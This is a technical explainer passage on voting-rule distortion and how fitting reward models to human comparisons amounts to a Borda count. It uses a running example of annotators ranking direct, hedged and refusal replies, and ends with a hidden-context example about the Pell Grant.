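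The welfare of x is then 100 from its supporters plus 9 from the other 900 people, or 109. Those 900 people contribute 9 whichever alternative the lottery picks. The supporters get something only when it picks x, so they contribute at most 100 × 1/10 = 10 in expectation. The lottery's expected welfare is therefore at most 19, and the distortion is at least 109/19, or about 5.7.

With m alternatives, n agents and √m groups, x has a welfare of more than n/√m. Its supporters contribute at most n/m to the lottery's expected welfare, and everyone else contributes less than n/m, so the ratio of x's welfare to the lottery's is more than √m/2. The adversary can force this loss because the rankings contain equally large groups with different favorites and no information about which group cares about the outcome.

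### Harmonic scores

Boutilier and colleagues also found a rule that comes close to this floor. It uses a new scoring function they call the harmonic scoring function, which gives an alternative 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place, and so on.

If an agent ranks x in kth place, each of the k−1 alternatives above it is worth at least as much to that agent as x is. Since the agent's utilities sum to 1, x is worth at most 1/k. An alternative's harmonic score adds up these limits across agents, so it is an upper bound on the alternative's welfare. For D, the score is 45 + 55/3 ≈ 63.3, the same maximum as before.

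The rule tosses a coin. On heads, it picks an alternative uniformly at random. On tails, it picks one with probability proportional to its harmonic score. The proof that this works has three steps:

1. **The scores have a limited total.** Each agent hands out 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m points, which is at most ln m + 1. All the scores together are therefore at most n(ln m + 1).
2. **Suppose the best alternative has a high score**, at least n√((ln m + 1)/m). Then, on tails, the rule picks it often enough that its overall probability is at least 1 / (2√(m(ln m + 1))). The expected welfare is at least that fraction of the best.
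3. **Suppose instead that its score is lower.** The score is a ceiling, so even the best alternative has a welfare below n√((ln m + 1)/m). On heads, the rule has an expected welfare of n/m, because each agent's average utility is 1/m. Heads come up half the time, which contributes n/(2m), and this is again at least the same fraction of the best.

The rule's distortion is at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)). For 100 alternatives, this upper bound is about 47 and the lower bound is about 5, so the constants leave a wide gap between them. On the D/H/R profile, the rule picks D 34 percent of the time and H and R 33 percent each, and its distortion is about 1.88.

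Boutilier and colleagues lowered the bound to order √m × log\* m with a more intricate rule. The term log\* m is how many times one has to take the logarithm, starting from m, before the result is 1 or less. It is at most 5 for any realistic number of alternatives, so the remaining gap mattered mainly in theory.

### The best lottery for one profile

A rule with a good guarantee across all profiles may still be a poor choice for the profile a developer has, so Boutilier and colleagues also showed how to compute the lottery with the lowest distortion on any given profile.

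The problem is difficult because the lottery's probabilities and the adversary's utilities are both unknown, and expected welfare multiplies one by the other. If the lottery is fixed, finding the worst utilities is a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum of the unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums. Computers can solve such programs quickly. If the lottery is also unknown, the products of probabilities and utilities make the problem nonlinear.

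Duality gets around this. Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. Any solution to the dual of the adversary's problem gives an upper bound on the distortion that holds for all possible utilities. The constraints on that solution are linear and contain the lottery's probabilities but no utilities. The full program combines m sets of these constraints, one for each alternative that might be best, and finds the lottery with the smallest upper bound on distortion.

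For the 100 annotators, only three sets of utilities end up mattering. Each makes one reply as good as the rankings allow:

| Utilities most favorable to | Welfare of D | Welfare of H | Welfare of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 63.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| H | 22.5 | 60 | 17.5 |
| R | 15 | 25 | 60 |

The best lottery picks D about 36 percent of the time and each of the others about 32 percent. In the first row, its expected welfare is 0.36 × 63.3 + 0.64 × 18.3, or about 34.5, which gives a distortion of 1.83. The other two rows also give 1.83. Any change in the probabilities would raise the distortion in at least one row.

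In this example, the optimum is barely better than a uniform lottery. Boutilier and colleagues could not determine whether the best lottery stays within order √m on every profile.

### Stable lotteries close the gap

In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, first presented in 2022, Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024) found a rule whose distortion is at most 2√m. The best lottery for a profile is at least as good as the one their rule chooses for that profile, so it satisfies the same bound.

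The idea comes from the theory of electing committees. Suppose a committee of k alternatives must represent n agents. If many agents prefer some alternative outside the committee to every member, the committee represents them badly. A stable lottery is a lottery over committees of size k such that, for every alternative x, the expected number of agents who prefer x to every member is less than n/k.

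Such a lottery always exists. The proof uses a game in which one player chooses a committee of k members and the other chooses a challenger. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the committee player can do as well moving first as moving second, so we can assume that player knows the probabilities with which the challenger will be drawn and draws the k members from the same probabilities. The challenger and the members are then k + 1 draws from one distribution, so by symmetry the chance that any given agent strictly prefers the challenger to all the members is at most 1/(k + 1).

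With probability 1/2, the voting rule picks an alternative uniformly at random. Otherwise, it draws a committee of k = √m alternatives from the stable lottery and picks a random member. Let x be the alternative with the highest welfare. Agents who prefer x to every member of the committee lose at most 1 each, the largest possible utility, and all other agents like some member at least as much as x. The committee's members therefore have a combined expected welfare of at least the welfare of x minus n/√m. Picking one member at random gives 1/√m of that in expectation. The uniform half of the rule offsets the n/√m loss, so the rule's expected welfare is at least 1/(2√m) of the welfare of x.

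Ebadian and colleagues conclude that, at least in some settings, a rule that aims for high welfare benefits from being fair. A rule that gives little weight to a large group's favorites loses a lot of welfare if that group cares much more about the outcome than everyone else does.

Ebadian and colleagues also study Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the agents' utilities. It needs no normalization, because doubling one agent's utilities raises it by the same factor for every alternative and changes no comparison. It falls to zero if a lottery gives any agent zero utility. They found a rule whose Nash welfare is always within a factor of 2(1 + ln 2m) of the best, and proved that no rule can improve on order log m. For 100 alternatives, their bound is about 12.6, compared with 20 for ordinary welfare.

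The older harmonic rule still has the advantage of being strategyproof. Bhaskar and co-authors showed in 2018 that every strategyproof rule has a distortion of at least order √(m log m), which the harmonic rule matches. Requiring strategyproofness therefore increases the worst-case loss only slightly when each person's utilities sum to 1. In the RLHF model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which doesn't assume this, the loss could grow in proportion to the number of people giving feedback.

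Rules that always return a single winner do much worse. At least n/m voters rank the plurality winner first, and each gets utility of at least 1/m from it, so its welfare is at least n/m². No alternative has welfare above n, so plurality's distortion is at most m².

No other deterministic rule can do better by more than a constant factor. Suppose everyone ranks the same alternative, c, second, and first places are divided equally among the other m−1. If the rule picks c, it may be that all agents value only their first choice, which makes c worthless. If the rule picks one of the others, its supporters could be indifferent among all the alternatives, while everyone else splits their value equally between their favorite and c. The distortion in this second case is m(m−2)/2 + 1, which is already 41 for ten alternatives. The same rankings are therefore consistent with c being either the best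 choice or worthless.

Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, found that lotteries still have lower distortion than deterministic rules when alternatives arrive one at a time and the rule must either keep its current choice or permanently replace it. The distortion of deterministic rules can then also grow with the number of agents n, in proportion to mn. The randomized harmonic rule keeps its bound of order √(m log m).

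### Exact numbers for two to five alternatives

Results like "order √m" describe how the loss grows with m but leave out constants. An annotator typically compares two responses or ranks a handful, and with so few responses the constants can matter more than the growth. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) computed these constants in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*.

They start from the fact that, for any profile and any lottery, some worst case is all-or-nothing, meaning that each agent values their top r alternatives at 1/r each and the rest at zero, where r can differ between agents. All the worst cases for the 100 annotators above have this form. Every set of utilities that sums to 1 and fits a given ranking is a weighted average of the m all-or-nothing sets for that ranking. For example, utilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are a weighted average of 30 percent "only the first", 40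 percent "the first two equally" and 30 percent "all three equally". Because the adversary's objective is linear in each agent's utilities, at least one of the all-or-nothing sets in the average serves the adversary as well as the average does.

This leads to a simpler linear program for the best lottery. Its size grows with nm, compared with nm² for the 2012 program. On 7,742 real preference profiles from PrefLib, a public collection, the median running time fell from 52 seconds to less than one second.

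The same insight allowed them to find the exact distortion of rules that pick an alternative with probability proportional to its score:

| Rule | 2 alternatives | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lottery rule can get below | 1.500 | 1.835 | 2.092 | 2.303 |
| Best possible scores | 1.500 | 1.870 | 2.188 | 2.474 |
| Harmonic scores | 1.556 | 1.987 | 2.354 | 2.682 |
| Borda scores | 1.522 | 2.000 | 2.556 | 3.148 |
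| Harmonic scores half the time, uniform otherwise | 1.714 | 2.276 | 2.751 | 3.173 |
| Plurality scores | 1.522 | 2.155 | 3.000 | 4.000 |
| Best scoring function that returns a single winner | 3 | 5.5 | 8.333 | 11.418 |

The half-and-half rule from the proof above has the slowest growth in distortion among rules of this type, so it was the best choice under the earlier theory. But with up to five alternatives, plain harmonic scores and Borda scores both do better in every column. The uniform half protects against cases that arise only when there are many alternatives, and with few it mostly wastes probability on bad ones.

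The best scores lie between plurality and harmonic scores. With three alternatives, the best scores for first, second and third place are about 0.78, 0.19 and 0.04, so a second place is worth about a quarter of a first place. It is worth nothing under plurality and half of a first place under both Borda and harmonic scores.

The D/H/R profile is about as hard as profiles with three alternatives get. Its best lottery has a distortion of 1.833, compared with 1.835 for the hardest profile that Ebadian and colleagues found in their search. A well-chosen lottery guarantees more than half of the best possible welfare with three alternatives, and about 40 percent with five.

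### Utilities as distances

In 2015 Elliot Anshelevich and co-authors replaced the assumption that utilities sum to 1 with the assumption that agents and alternatives sit at unknown points in a space. An agent's cost for an alternative is the distance between them, so agents rank closer alternatives higher. The best alternative has the lowest total cost across agents. A voting rule's metric distortion is the worst-case ratio between the total cost of the alternative it chooses and the lowest possible total cost.

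No normalization is necessary because distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that going between two points through a third is never shorter than going directly. This limits how much agents' opinions can differ. For example, two agents who are both very close to D must be at nearly the same distance from H.

Suppose there are only two replies, D and H, two units apart, and half the agents prefer each. If the rule picks D, the adversary places H's supporters at H and D's supporters halfway between the two replies. D is then 2 units from each of H's supporters and 1 unit from each of D's supporters, while H is 0 units from the first group and 1 unit from the second. The total distance to D is three times the total distance to H, so no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. Tossing a coin between D and H reduces the ratio to 2.

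Some rules always achieve 3. In the simplest, Plurality Veto, each alternative starts with one point per first-place vote. The agents then take turns removing a point from the alternative they like least among those that still have points, and the last alternative left wins. In the example, H wins whatever order the 100 annotators go in.

H does worst when utilities sum to 1 but does well when they are distances. Suppose again that D and H are two units apart. The 55 annotators who prefer H to D are each at least one unit from D, so D's total distance from all annotators is at least 55. Picking H instead adds nothing for those 55 and at most 2 units for each of the other 45, or 90 in all. H's total distance is therefore at most 1 + 90/55, or 2.64, times D's. The same calculation against R gives 2.08. D's total distance can be 3.44 times H's, which happens when the 45 are halfway between D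 and H, and everyone else is at H, along with R.

Gkatzelis and colleagues show that this conflict is general. In the first model, plurality is within a constant factor of the best deterministic rule, but its metric distortion grows with m. Plurality Veto is optimal in the metric model, but its distortion in the first model grows with the number of agents. Gkatzelis and colleagues constructed new rules that are close to optimal in both models, which is useful because a developer can rarely check which model fits. Distances are a natural way to describe how cautious people want a reply to be, but less natural when the replies differ in ways that matter only to some people.

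Lotteries improve on 3 in the metric model, and the best possible value is now known to lie between 2.1126 and 2.1248. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) proved the upper bound in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, using a generalization of stable lotteries. The main ideas for their analysis came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) showed that a lottery over only two alternatives can also get below 3, though their proof guarantees only a tiny improvement. Such lotteries are easier to explain and audit than lotteries over many alternatives.

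Cai and colleagues show that rules that use only the totals of head-to-head votes, such as Borda and maximal lotteries, cannot guarantee a distortion below 3. A rule that uses how often each alternative is the favorite in each group of three can guarantee 7/3, or about 2.33. If the metric model is right, asking annotators for the best of three responses therefore supports a better guarantee than any number of pairwise comparisons.

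### Are the worst cases too unrealistic to matter?

H's ratio reaches 7.75 only if the utilities are peculiar. The 45 annotators who want a direct answer must find a hedged one as useless as a refusal, the 35 who want a refusal must find a hedged answer as bad as a direct one, and the 20 who ranked H first must be indifferent among all three. If the 45 instead gave D a utility of 0.8 and H 0.2, with everyone else's utilities unchanged, the ratio would fall to 2.7. If the 35 also gave H, their second choice, 0.2, it would fall to 1.9.

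Boutilier and colleagues themselves call the worst-case model the "least practical" of the three they study. When utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, the Borda count gives the highest expected welfare of any rule, and it picks H.

A distortion of 7.75 therefore means that the rankings alone cannot rule out a loss of that size, not that H is expected to lose that much welfare. The upper bounds are useful because they hold without any data on how utilities are distributed. Cai and colleagues defend the metric model by arguing that a rule that does tolerably well in every space consistent with the rankings is unlikely to behave unreasonably, even if no such space exists. But a guarantee can be too weak to be much use. For example, a bound of 20 for 100 alternatives still allows a loss of 95 percent of the available welfare.

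A more serious problem is that the order of the replies depends on how one measures the loss. Distortion divides the best welfare by the welfare achieved, so it is large for choices whose guaranteed welfare is close to zero. Regret is instead the largest possible difference between the two. D has a regret of 45, which occurs when R is best. R and H also have a regret of 45, which occurs when D is best, so the three replies are tied by this measure.

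RoboVote, a free website that helps groups make decisions, applies the hidden-utility approach to questions of taste. Caragiannis, Nath, Procaccia and Shah built the site around regret because rules that minimize regret did better than rules that minimize distortion in the experiments in their paper, *Subset Selection via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (2017). They also chose a deterministic rule, although lotteries offer better guarantees.

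The worst case may be most useful to a developer as a guide to what to ask next. H's high distortion depends mainly on whether the 45 annotators who want a direct answer would benefit at all from a hedged one. The rankings cannot show this, but asking those annotators a single follow-up question might.

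## Which rule is best when something is known about the utilities?

The worst-case model lets an adversary choose any utilities that fit the rankings. A developer usually knows more about the utilities than the rankings reveal. Past ratings might show that most people find most replies fairly useful, or that a typical person values only one reply in ten. Boutilier and colleagues built two further models for such cases. In the average-case model, the developer knows the probability distribution that people's utilities come from, while in the learning model they have only a sample of past utilities.

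### Points equal to expected utilities

In the average-case model, each agent independently draws a set of utilities, one per alternative, from the same distribution. The distribution must be neutral, meaning that relabeling the alternatives doesn't change any probabilities. Utilities no longer have to sum to 1. The optimal rule always picks an alternative with the highest expected welfare given the agents' rankings.

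Boutilier and colleagues proved that when the distribution of utilities is neutral, the rule that maximizes expected welfare is always a scoring function. Under such a distribution, an agent's second choice has the same expected utility whichever alternative it is, and likewise for every other position. If the rule gives each position its expected utility as points, an alternative's total equals its expected welfare, so the alternative with the highest total wins.

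Their proof takes a longer route, through a theorem that Peyton Young published in 1975. Young considered rules that depend only on how many agents hold each ranking and that may return several tied winners. Such a rule is a scoring function if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Neutrality:** relabeling the alternatives relabels the winners in the same way.
- **Consistency:** if two separate groups of agents have some winners in common, the two groups together choose exactly those.
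- **Continuity:** if one group has a single winner, enough copies of that group will outvote any other group.

Maximizing expected welfare satisfies neutrality, consistency and continuity. Neutrality follows from the distribution. The rule is consistent because an alternative's expected welfare in a merged group is the sum of its expected welfare in the two parts, so an alternative that is best in both parts beats any that is not. It is continuous because copying a group enough times makes its winner's lead larger than any deficit that winner has in another group.

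If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the optimal rule is the Borda count. We can see why by placing m + 1 random points on a circle of circumference 1 and cutting the circle at the first point, which becomes both 0 and 1. The other m points are the utilities. By symmetry, the m + 1 gaps have the same average length, 1/(m + 1), so the expected utilities fall in equal steps from m/(m + 1) to 1/(m + 1), just as Borda scores fall in equal steps from one rank to the next.

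With three replies, the expected utilities are 3/4 for an annotator's first choice, 1/2 for the second and 1/4 for the third. For the 100 annotators, the hedged answer H has an expected welfare of 55, while the direct answer D and the refusal R have 47.5 each. H is therefore the best choice here, although it had the worst distortion of the three at 7.75.

H is also a safe choice under these assumptions. The chance that D has higher welfare is about one in 10,000, because the random differences among 100 independent annotators largely cancel out.

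Others had reached similar results. Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, found that Borda is markedly better than plurality with three or more candidates, and about as good as any voting system can be when there are many candidates. According to Boutilier and colleagues, Weber used a different measure and compared only scoring functions, whereas their result covers every rule and any number of agents. Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, independently proved that the optimal rule is a scoring function, but under the stronger assumption that an agent's utilities for different alternatives are independent. Boutilier and colleagues allow some agents to give every alternative a high utility and others to give every alternative a low one.

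### Other distributions, other winners

Borda is optimal for uniform utilities because they are evenly spaced on average. Apesteguia and colleagues worked out the best points for unevenly spaced utilities. If high utilities are more common than low ones, an agent's top choices tend to be close together in utility and the bottom ones far apart, so the best points differ most between the bottom positions, as in a vote against one's least favorite alternative. If low utilities are more common, the best points differ most between the top positions, which moves the rule toward plurality.

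The best rule can depend heavily on what is known about the utilities. Suppose each annotator finds each reply either useful, with utility 1, or useless, with utility 0. Each reply is useful with probability p, independently of the others, and annotators order equally good replies at random. With three replies, if first place gets 1 point and last place gets 0, the best score for second place is p.

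| Utilities | Points for first, second, third | D | H | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful with probability 0.8 | 1, 0.8, 0 | 45 | **84** | 51 |
| Uniform | 1, 0.5, 0 | 45 | **60** | 45 |
| Exponential (many low, a few very high) | 1, 0.33, 0 | 45 | **46.7** | 41.7 |
| Useful with probability 0.2 | 1, 0.2, 0 | **45** | 36 | 39 |

H wins if a second place is worth more than 31 percent of a first place, and D wins if it is worth less. In the last row, picking H instead of D would reduce expected welfare by about a fifth.

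The best rule depends on the developer's aim as well as the distribution of utilities. Apesteguia and colleagues show that a developer who judges a reply by how well it serves the worst-off person should move the points toward voting against the least favorite, while one who judges it by the best-off person should move them toward plurality.

With three alternatives, Borda is the best rule for any symmetric distribution of utilities, which *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) showed for large populations. With more alternatives, symmetry does not guarantee this. For example, with seven alternatives and normally distributed utilities, the best points from first to last place, on a scale from 1 to −1, are 1, 0.56, 0.26, 0, −0.26, −0.56 and −1. Borda would give 0.67 and 0.33 for second and third place, so it leaves too small a gap between first and second place.

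No single rule does well for every distribution of utilities, which is a problem for a developer who doesn't know the distribution. Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023) proved this in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*. For any fraction, however small, they found a profile and two distributions such that no alternative achieves that fraction of the best expected welfare under both. The exception is a choice between two alternatives, where majority vote is optimal whatever the distribution.

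One proposed compromise is binomial voting. With m alternatives, the one a voter ranks kth gets as many points as there are ways to toss at least k heads with m coins. For three alternatives the points are 7, 4 and 1, which is equivalent to Borda. For five they are 31, 26, 16, 6 and 1, which separates the middle positions more than Borda does. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 with median ν, binomial voting achieves at least ν/2 of the best expected welfare. This guarantees 30 percent when the median is 0.6, but nothing when the median is zero.

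Borda still performs well when the assumed distribution is slightly wrong. Gonczarowski and colleagues show that it stays close to optimal for every distribution close enough to uniform, whereas a rule that is optimal for one distribution can do arbitrarily badly under another that is almost identical.

### The trouble with impartial culture

If agents draw their utilities independently from a neutral distribution, each is equally likely to hold any of the m! possible rankings. Social choice theorists call this assumption impartial culture, and Boutilier and colleagues describe it as unrealistic. In the painkiller example, the 100 annotators use only three of the six possible rankings, which has a chance of less than one in 10^28 under impartial culture. The calculation that favored H therefore relied on an assumption that the annotators' rankings rule out.

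Impartial culture also makes the choice of rule look less important than it is. Pivato points out that in a large population, this assumption gives all alternatives nearly the same average utility, so it hardly matters which one wins. For example, with 100 agents, eight alternatives and uniform utilities, the best alternative has on average only about 8 percent more welfare than one picked at random.

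The opposite can happen when high utilities are very rare. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) defines average distortion as the expected welfare of the best alternative divided by the expected welfare of the rule's choice. For uniform utilities, it is at most 2 even for a rule that ignores the rankings. But suppose each utility is 1 with probability 1/(nm) and 0 otherwise, so that on average one agent values one alternative and nobody values anything else. That agent ranks the valued alternative first, while the other agents are indifferent and choose their first-ranked alternatives at random. With enough agents, no rule that uses only rankings can reliably identify the one meaningful vote. Every such rule then has an average distortion of order m, about as bad as choosing at random.

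Few developers will face a case this extreme, where a question matters to only one annotator, but it shows that averaging over utilities doesn't guarantee a small loss. Caragiannis and Fehrs also found that, when all utilities are 0 or 1, asking each agent for a single utility is enough to keep the average distortion below a constant.

Pivato's model avoids the conflict with the observed rankings. It takes the profile as given, however lopsided, and treats only the strengths of the preferences as random. Each agent draws m utilities from a common distribution and assigns the highest to their first choice, the next highest to their second, and so on. Agents may also differ in the overall intensity of their preferences, and the developer need not know by how much. As the population grows, the scoring function that gives each rank its expected utility as points comes arbitrarily close to the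 highest possible welfare, with probability approaching 1. H's expected welfare of 55 therefore still holds without impartial culture.

The model still relies on the strong assumption that people with one ranking do not systematically feel more strongly than people with another. Two of the three sets of utilities invented earlier for the 100 annotators violate this assumption, because those who want D care most in one set and those who want R care most in the other.

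### When the Condorcet winner is also best for welfare

Rules other than scoring functions can also maximize welfare. In *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, Pivato (2014) compares two alternatives by subtracting each agent's utility for the second from their utility for the first. A majority prefers the first if the median difference is positive, and the first has higher welfare if the mean difference is positive. If the median and the mean have the same sign for every pair, a Condorcet winner exists and has the highest welfare.

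In the case where those who want D care most, switching from D to H lowers utility by 9 points for each of 45 annotators and raises it by 1 point for each of 35 and 2 points for each of 20. The median change is a gain of 1, so the majority prefers H. The mean change is a loss of 3.3, so D is better for welfare. The median and mean have opposite signs because a large minority has much more at stake than everyone else.

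Pivato proves that in large populations such disagreements become very unlikely under several models. In one, each agent's utilities come from a multivariate normal distribution in which the alternatives have different means. This model is much less restrictive than impartial culture because it allows some alternatives to be better than others and an agent's utilities to be correlated. In another, utility falls with distance, as in the metric model.

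These results depend on population size. Pivato calculates that with seven alternatives, 10,000 voters and illustrative values for the constants in the bound, the median and mean agree on every pair with a probability of at least 97.5 percent. With the 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT, the same formula gives no guarantee. The normal distribution is also symmetric, so it leaves out the kind of lopsided stakes that made D better than H.

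### Learning the points from data

Boutilier and colleagues expected their learning model to have the greatest practical impact of the three. It assumes no particular distribution of utilities, so agents' utilities may be correlated in any way and some alternatives may be stronger than others. The developer starts with a sample of utility profiles, each containing every agent's utilities in one past or simulated decision. The developer converts each profile into rankings, then looks for the points to give each ranking position so that the winners have the highest average welfare across the sample. They call the result the sample-optimal scoring function.

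With too few samples, the chosen points may fit accidents in the data. To come within ε of the best scoring function's expected welfare, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have a constant multiple of

(m log m + log(1/δ)) / ε²

sampled profiles. No method can manage with fewer than the order of (m + log(1/δ)) / ε², so the bound is nearly tight. For eight alternatives and ε = 0.1, on a scale where welfare runs from 0 to 1, the first term alone comes to 2,400 before the constant. The number of agents in each profile does not enter the formula.

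The m log m term reflects how flexible scoring functions are. The points are m unknown numbers, and whether one alternative outscores another on a given profile depends on a linear function of them. Across d profiles, these comparisons can have at most (2edm)^m combinations of outcomes, where e is about 2.718. Scoring functions would need 2^d combinations to fit every pattern of good and bad results on d profiles. This is impossible once d reaches 6m log₂ m, so larger samples start to constrain the choice. Simpler families need less data. A k-approval function gives one point to each of an agent's top k alternatives and none to the rest. Only k has to be chosen, so on the order of log(m/δ)/ε² samples is enough.

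Finding the sample-optimal points is computationally hard. A small change in the points usually changes no winner, so average welfare stays flat and then jumps when a winner changes. It therefore can't guide a gradual search for better points. Boutilier and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get within about 0.17 percent of the optimum.

They therefore wrote the problem as a mixed integer program, in which some unknowns can take any value and others must be whole numbers. The points are of the first kind, but they must add up to 1, and a lower position can't earn more than a higher one. For each sample and each pair of alternatives, a 0-or-1 variable records whether the first alternative's total is at least as high as the second's. Further variables identify the winners and split ties evenly. With eight alternatives and 100 samples, the program has 13,700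 variables. General-purpose software took 23.6 hours to reach a solution within about 1.5 percent of the optimum.

### Two experiments

Boutilier and colleagues first tested Borda on simulated uniform utilities, for which it maximizes expected welfare but does not necessarily minimize distortion. For several combinations of m and n, they generated 1,000 random profiles and divided the welfare of the best alternative by that of the Borda winner. The average ratio was well under 1.01 in every setting, and no profile's ratio exceeded 1.1. These low ratios are only modestly impressive, because even a random choice loses little welfare under impartial culture.

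The second experiment used real ratings from Jester, a collection of 4.1 million ratings of 100 jokes. Boutilier and colleagues took the eight most-rated jokes and the 50,699 users who had rated all eight, and treated the ratings as utilities. They learned points from 100 training profiles of 100 users each and divided the remaining users into 406 test profiles of the same size.

| Rule | Average distortion on test profiles | Worst profile |
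|---|---|---|
| Learned points, Borda and harmonic scores | below 1.009 for each | about 1.1 |
| 3-approval | 1.0113 | about 1.15 |

The learned points were 0.25, 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 and 0. The six middle jokes get similar points, with larger gaps separating them from the favorite and the least favorite. Apesteguia and colleagues' analysis leads to points of this shape when middle-ranked alternatives have similar utilities. Yet the learned rule did slightly worse than Borda on the test profiles, which Boutilier and colleagues attribute to mild overfitting. They note that their theory requires far more than 100 samples. A developer with little data may do better with Borda than with custom points.

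Boutilier and colleagues call these results "merely suggestive", and there are several reasons for caution. They shifted the ratings from a scale of −10 to 10 to one of 0 to 20, which pulls every ratio toward 1. Average ratings of 3 and 2, for example, have a ratio of 1.5 before the shift and 1.08 after it. They also did not compare the rules with a random choice of joke, so it is unclear how much of the low distortion is due to the rules. Treating ratings as utilities assumes that a 7 from one user means as much as a 7 from another. The test groups were random draws from the same users, rating the same eight jokes as in training, so the experiment did not test the points on new alternatives or a different population.

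### When preferences are linked

Gonczarowski and colleagues regard the assumption that utilities are independent and identically distributed as the main limitation of their work. In practice, some alternatives are better than others, and an American voter whose favorite candidate is a Republican will probably prefer a second Republican to a Democrat. They defend the assumption by arguing that such assumptions are common and that the resulting insights often generalize well.

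Some evidence supports this for Borda. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, ran simulations that varied the number of candidates, the number of voters, and the correlations in the model. Borda performed well and plurality performed poorly. Borda also did well on the Jester ratings, which come from real people and so contain whatever correlations those people's tastes have.

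Correlations between agents' utilities mainly affect how confident a developer can be. Suppose all annotators with the same ranking share the same utilities, perhaps because they have the same reason for their view, and these utilities are still drawn from a uniform distribution. H's expected welfare remains 55 and D's 47.5. But there are now three independent draws instead of 100, so the chance that D is better than H rises from about one in 10,000 to about one in four. Adding more annotators with the same three rankings would not reduce that chance.

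If strength of feeling depends on which reply people favor, H may no longer be the best choice even on average. Expected welfare is still a sum over agents, so the best rule still awards points, but the points now depend on an agent's whole ranking. If the developer knew that the people who want a direct answer care most, as in the earlier example, each first place for D would earn 10 points, and each first place from the 35 people who want a refusal would earn only 3. A learned scoring function cannot do this, because it gives the same points for a position whichever reply fills it. To use a rule that does, the developer would need good evidence about how much each group cares, and would have to tell the 35 that their first choice counts for less than a third as much as a first choice of D.

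## Which voting rule does training on human comparisons already apply?

A developer who fits a reward model to human comparisons is already using a voting rule. In the simplest case, with unlimited data and a reward model that can give every response any score, that rule is the Borda count. The rule changes if the developer trains on majority labels or if the reward model is too simple to score every response freely. Even under the Borda count, near-identical responses can change the winner.

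### Why the fit gives Borda scores

Take one prompt, and let P(x, y) be the share of annotators who prefer response x to response y. The reward model gives x a score r(x) and predicts this share as σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is the Bradley–Terry formula. Training looks for the scores that minimize the sum of −P(x, y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)) over all ordered pairs. Suppose that annotators compare all pairs equally often. The best scores then rank the responses by Borda score, which we can write as the average share of annotators who prefer a response to each of the others. The proof is short:

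1. **Totals must match.** At the best fit, a tiny change in r(x) leaves the loss unchanged, so the derivative of the loss with respect to r(x) is zero. That derivative is the sum, over all other responses y, of σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x, y). So the predicted shares for x add up to the same total as the actual shares.
2. **One function gives every total.** Add 1/2 to both totals, as if x had tied with itself. The predicted total is now F(r(x)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over all responses y, including x. F is the same function for every x.
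3. **The function only increases.** Each term of F rises with t, so a response has a higher score than another exactly when its actual total is higher. The actual totals give the Borda order.

In the painkiller example, 55 of the 100 annotators prefer the hedged answer H to the direct answer D, 65 prefer H to the refusal R, and 55 prefer R to D. H's Borda score is therefore 0.60, and D and R each score 0.45. The fitted scores predict that H beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. They match these averages but give the wrong percentage for every pair.

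The mathematics is much older than RLHF. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo published the identity in step 1 in 1929, in a paper on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Lowell Anderson and co-authors stated the link to Borda in roughly its current form in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to RLHF. The paper also covers the case where everyone prefers one response to all the others. Raising that response's score then always improves the fit, so no finite scores are best. A small penalty on large scores solves this without changing the Borda order.

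The result depends on which responses the developer samples, even when the annotators' opinions stay the same. In Halpern and colleagues' version, each comparison is between two independent draws from some distribution, such as a language model's own output, and a response's Borda score is its average share against a draw from that distribution. D and R tie only if H makes up exactly a third of the draws. D ranks above R if H is more common than that, because D does better against H than R does, and below R if H is rarer.

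Comparisons also limit which other rules a developer can use. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only scoring function computable from pairwise shares. Suppose one group of two annotators ranks three replies D, H, R and R, H, D, while a second group ranks them H, D, R and R, D, H. Every pair splits one to one within each group, so both groups produce the same comparison data. But under plurality, D and R tie in the first group, while H and R tie in the second. A developer who wants to use harmonic scores, or points learned from past utilities, has to keep the full rankings instead of breaking them into pairs.

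### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator was following, or error.

In a hypothetical example, a company's chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The chatbot asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the information out.

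Suppose, using invented numbers, that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 point for 80 percent of users and raises it by 50 points for the other 20 percent, the low-income students. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 9.2 points. The reward model learns only that 80 percent prefer to leave the grant out, and scores leaving it out 1.39 higher. It would learn the same gap if the low-income students gained only 2 points, in which case leaving the grant out would be better.

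Siththaranjan and colleagues describe how Borda differs from welfare. Welfare averages people's utilities for a response, while Borda first converts each person's utility into a percentile among the available responses and then averages the percentiles. A very strong preference therefore counts only to the extent that it moves a response up that person's ranking. As they point out, this is bad for the low-income students but gives some protection against a small group with extreme views.

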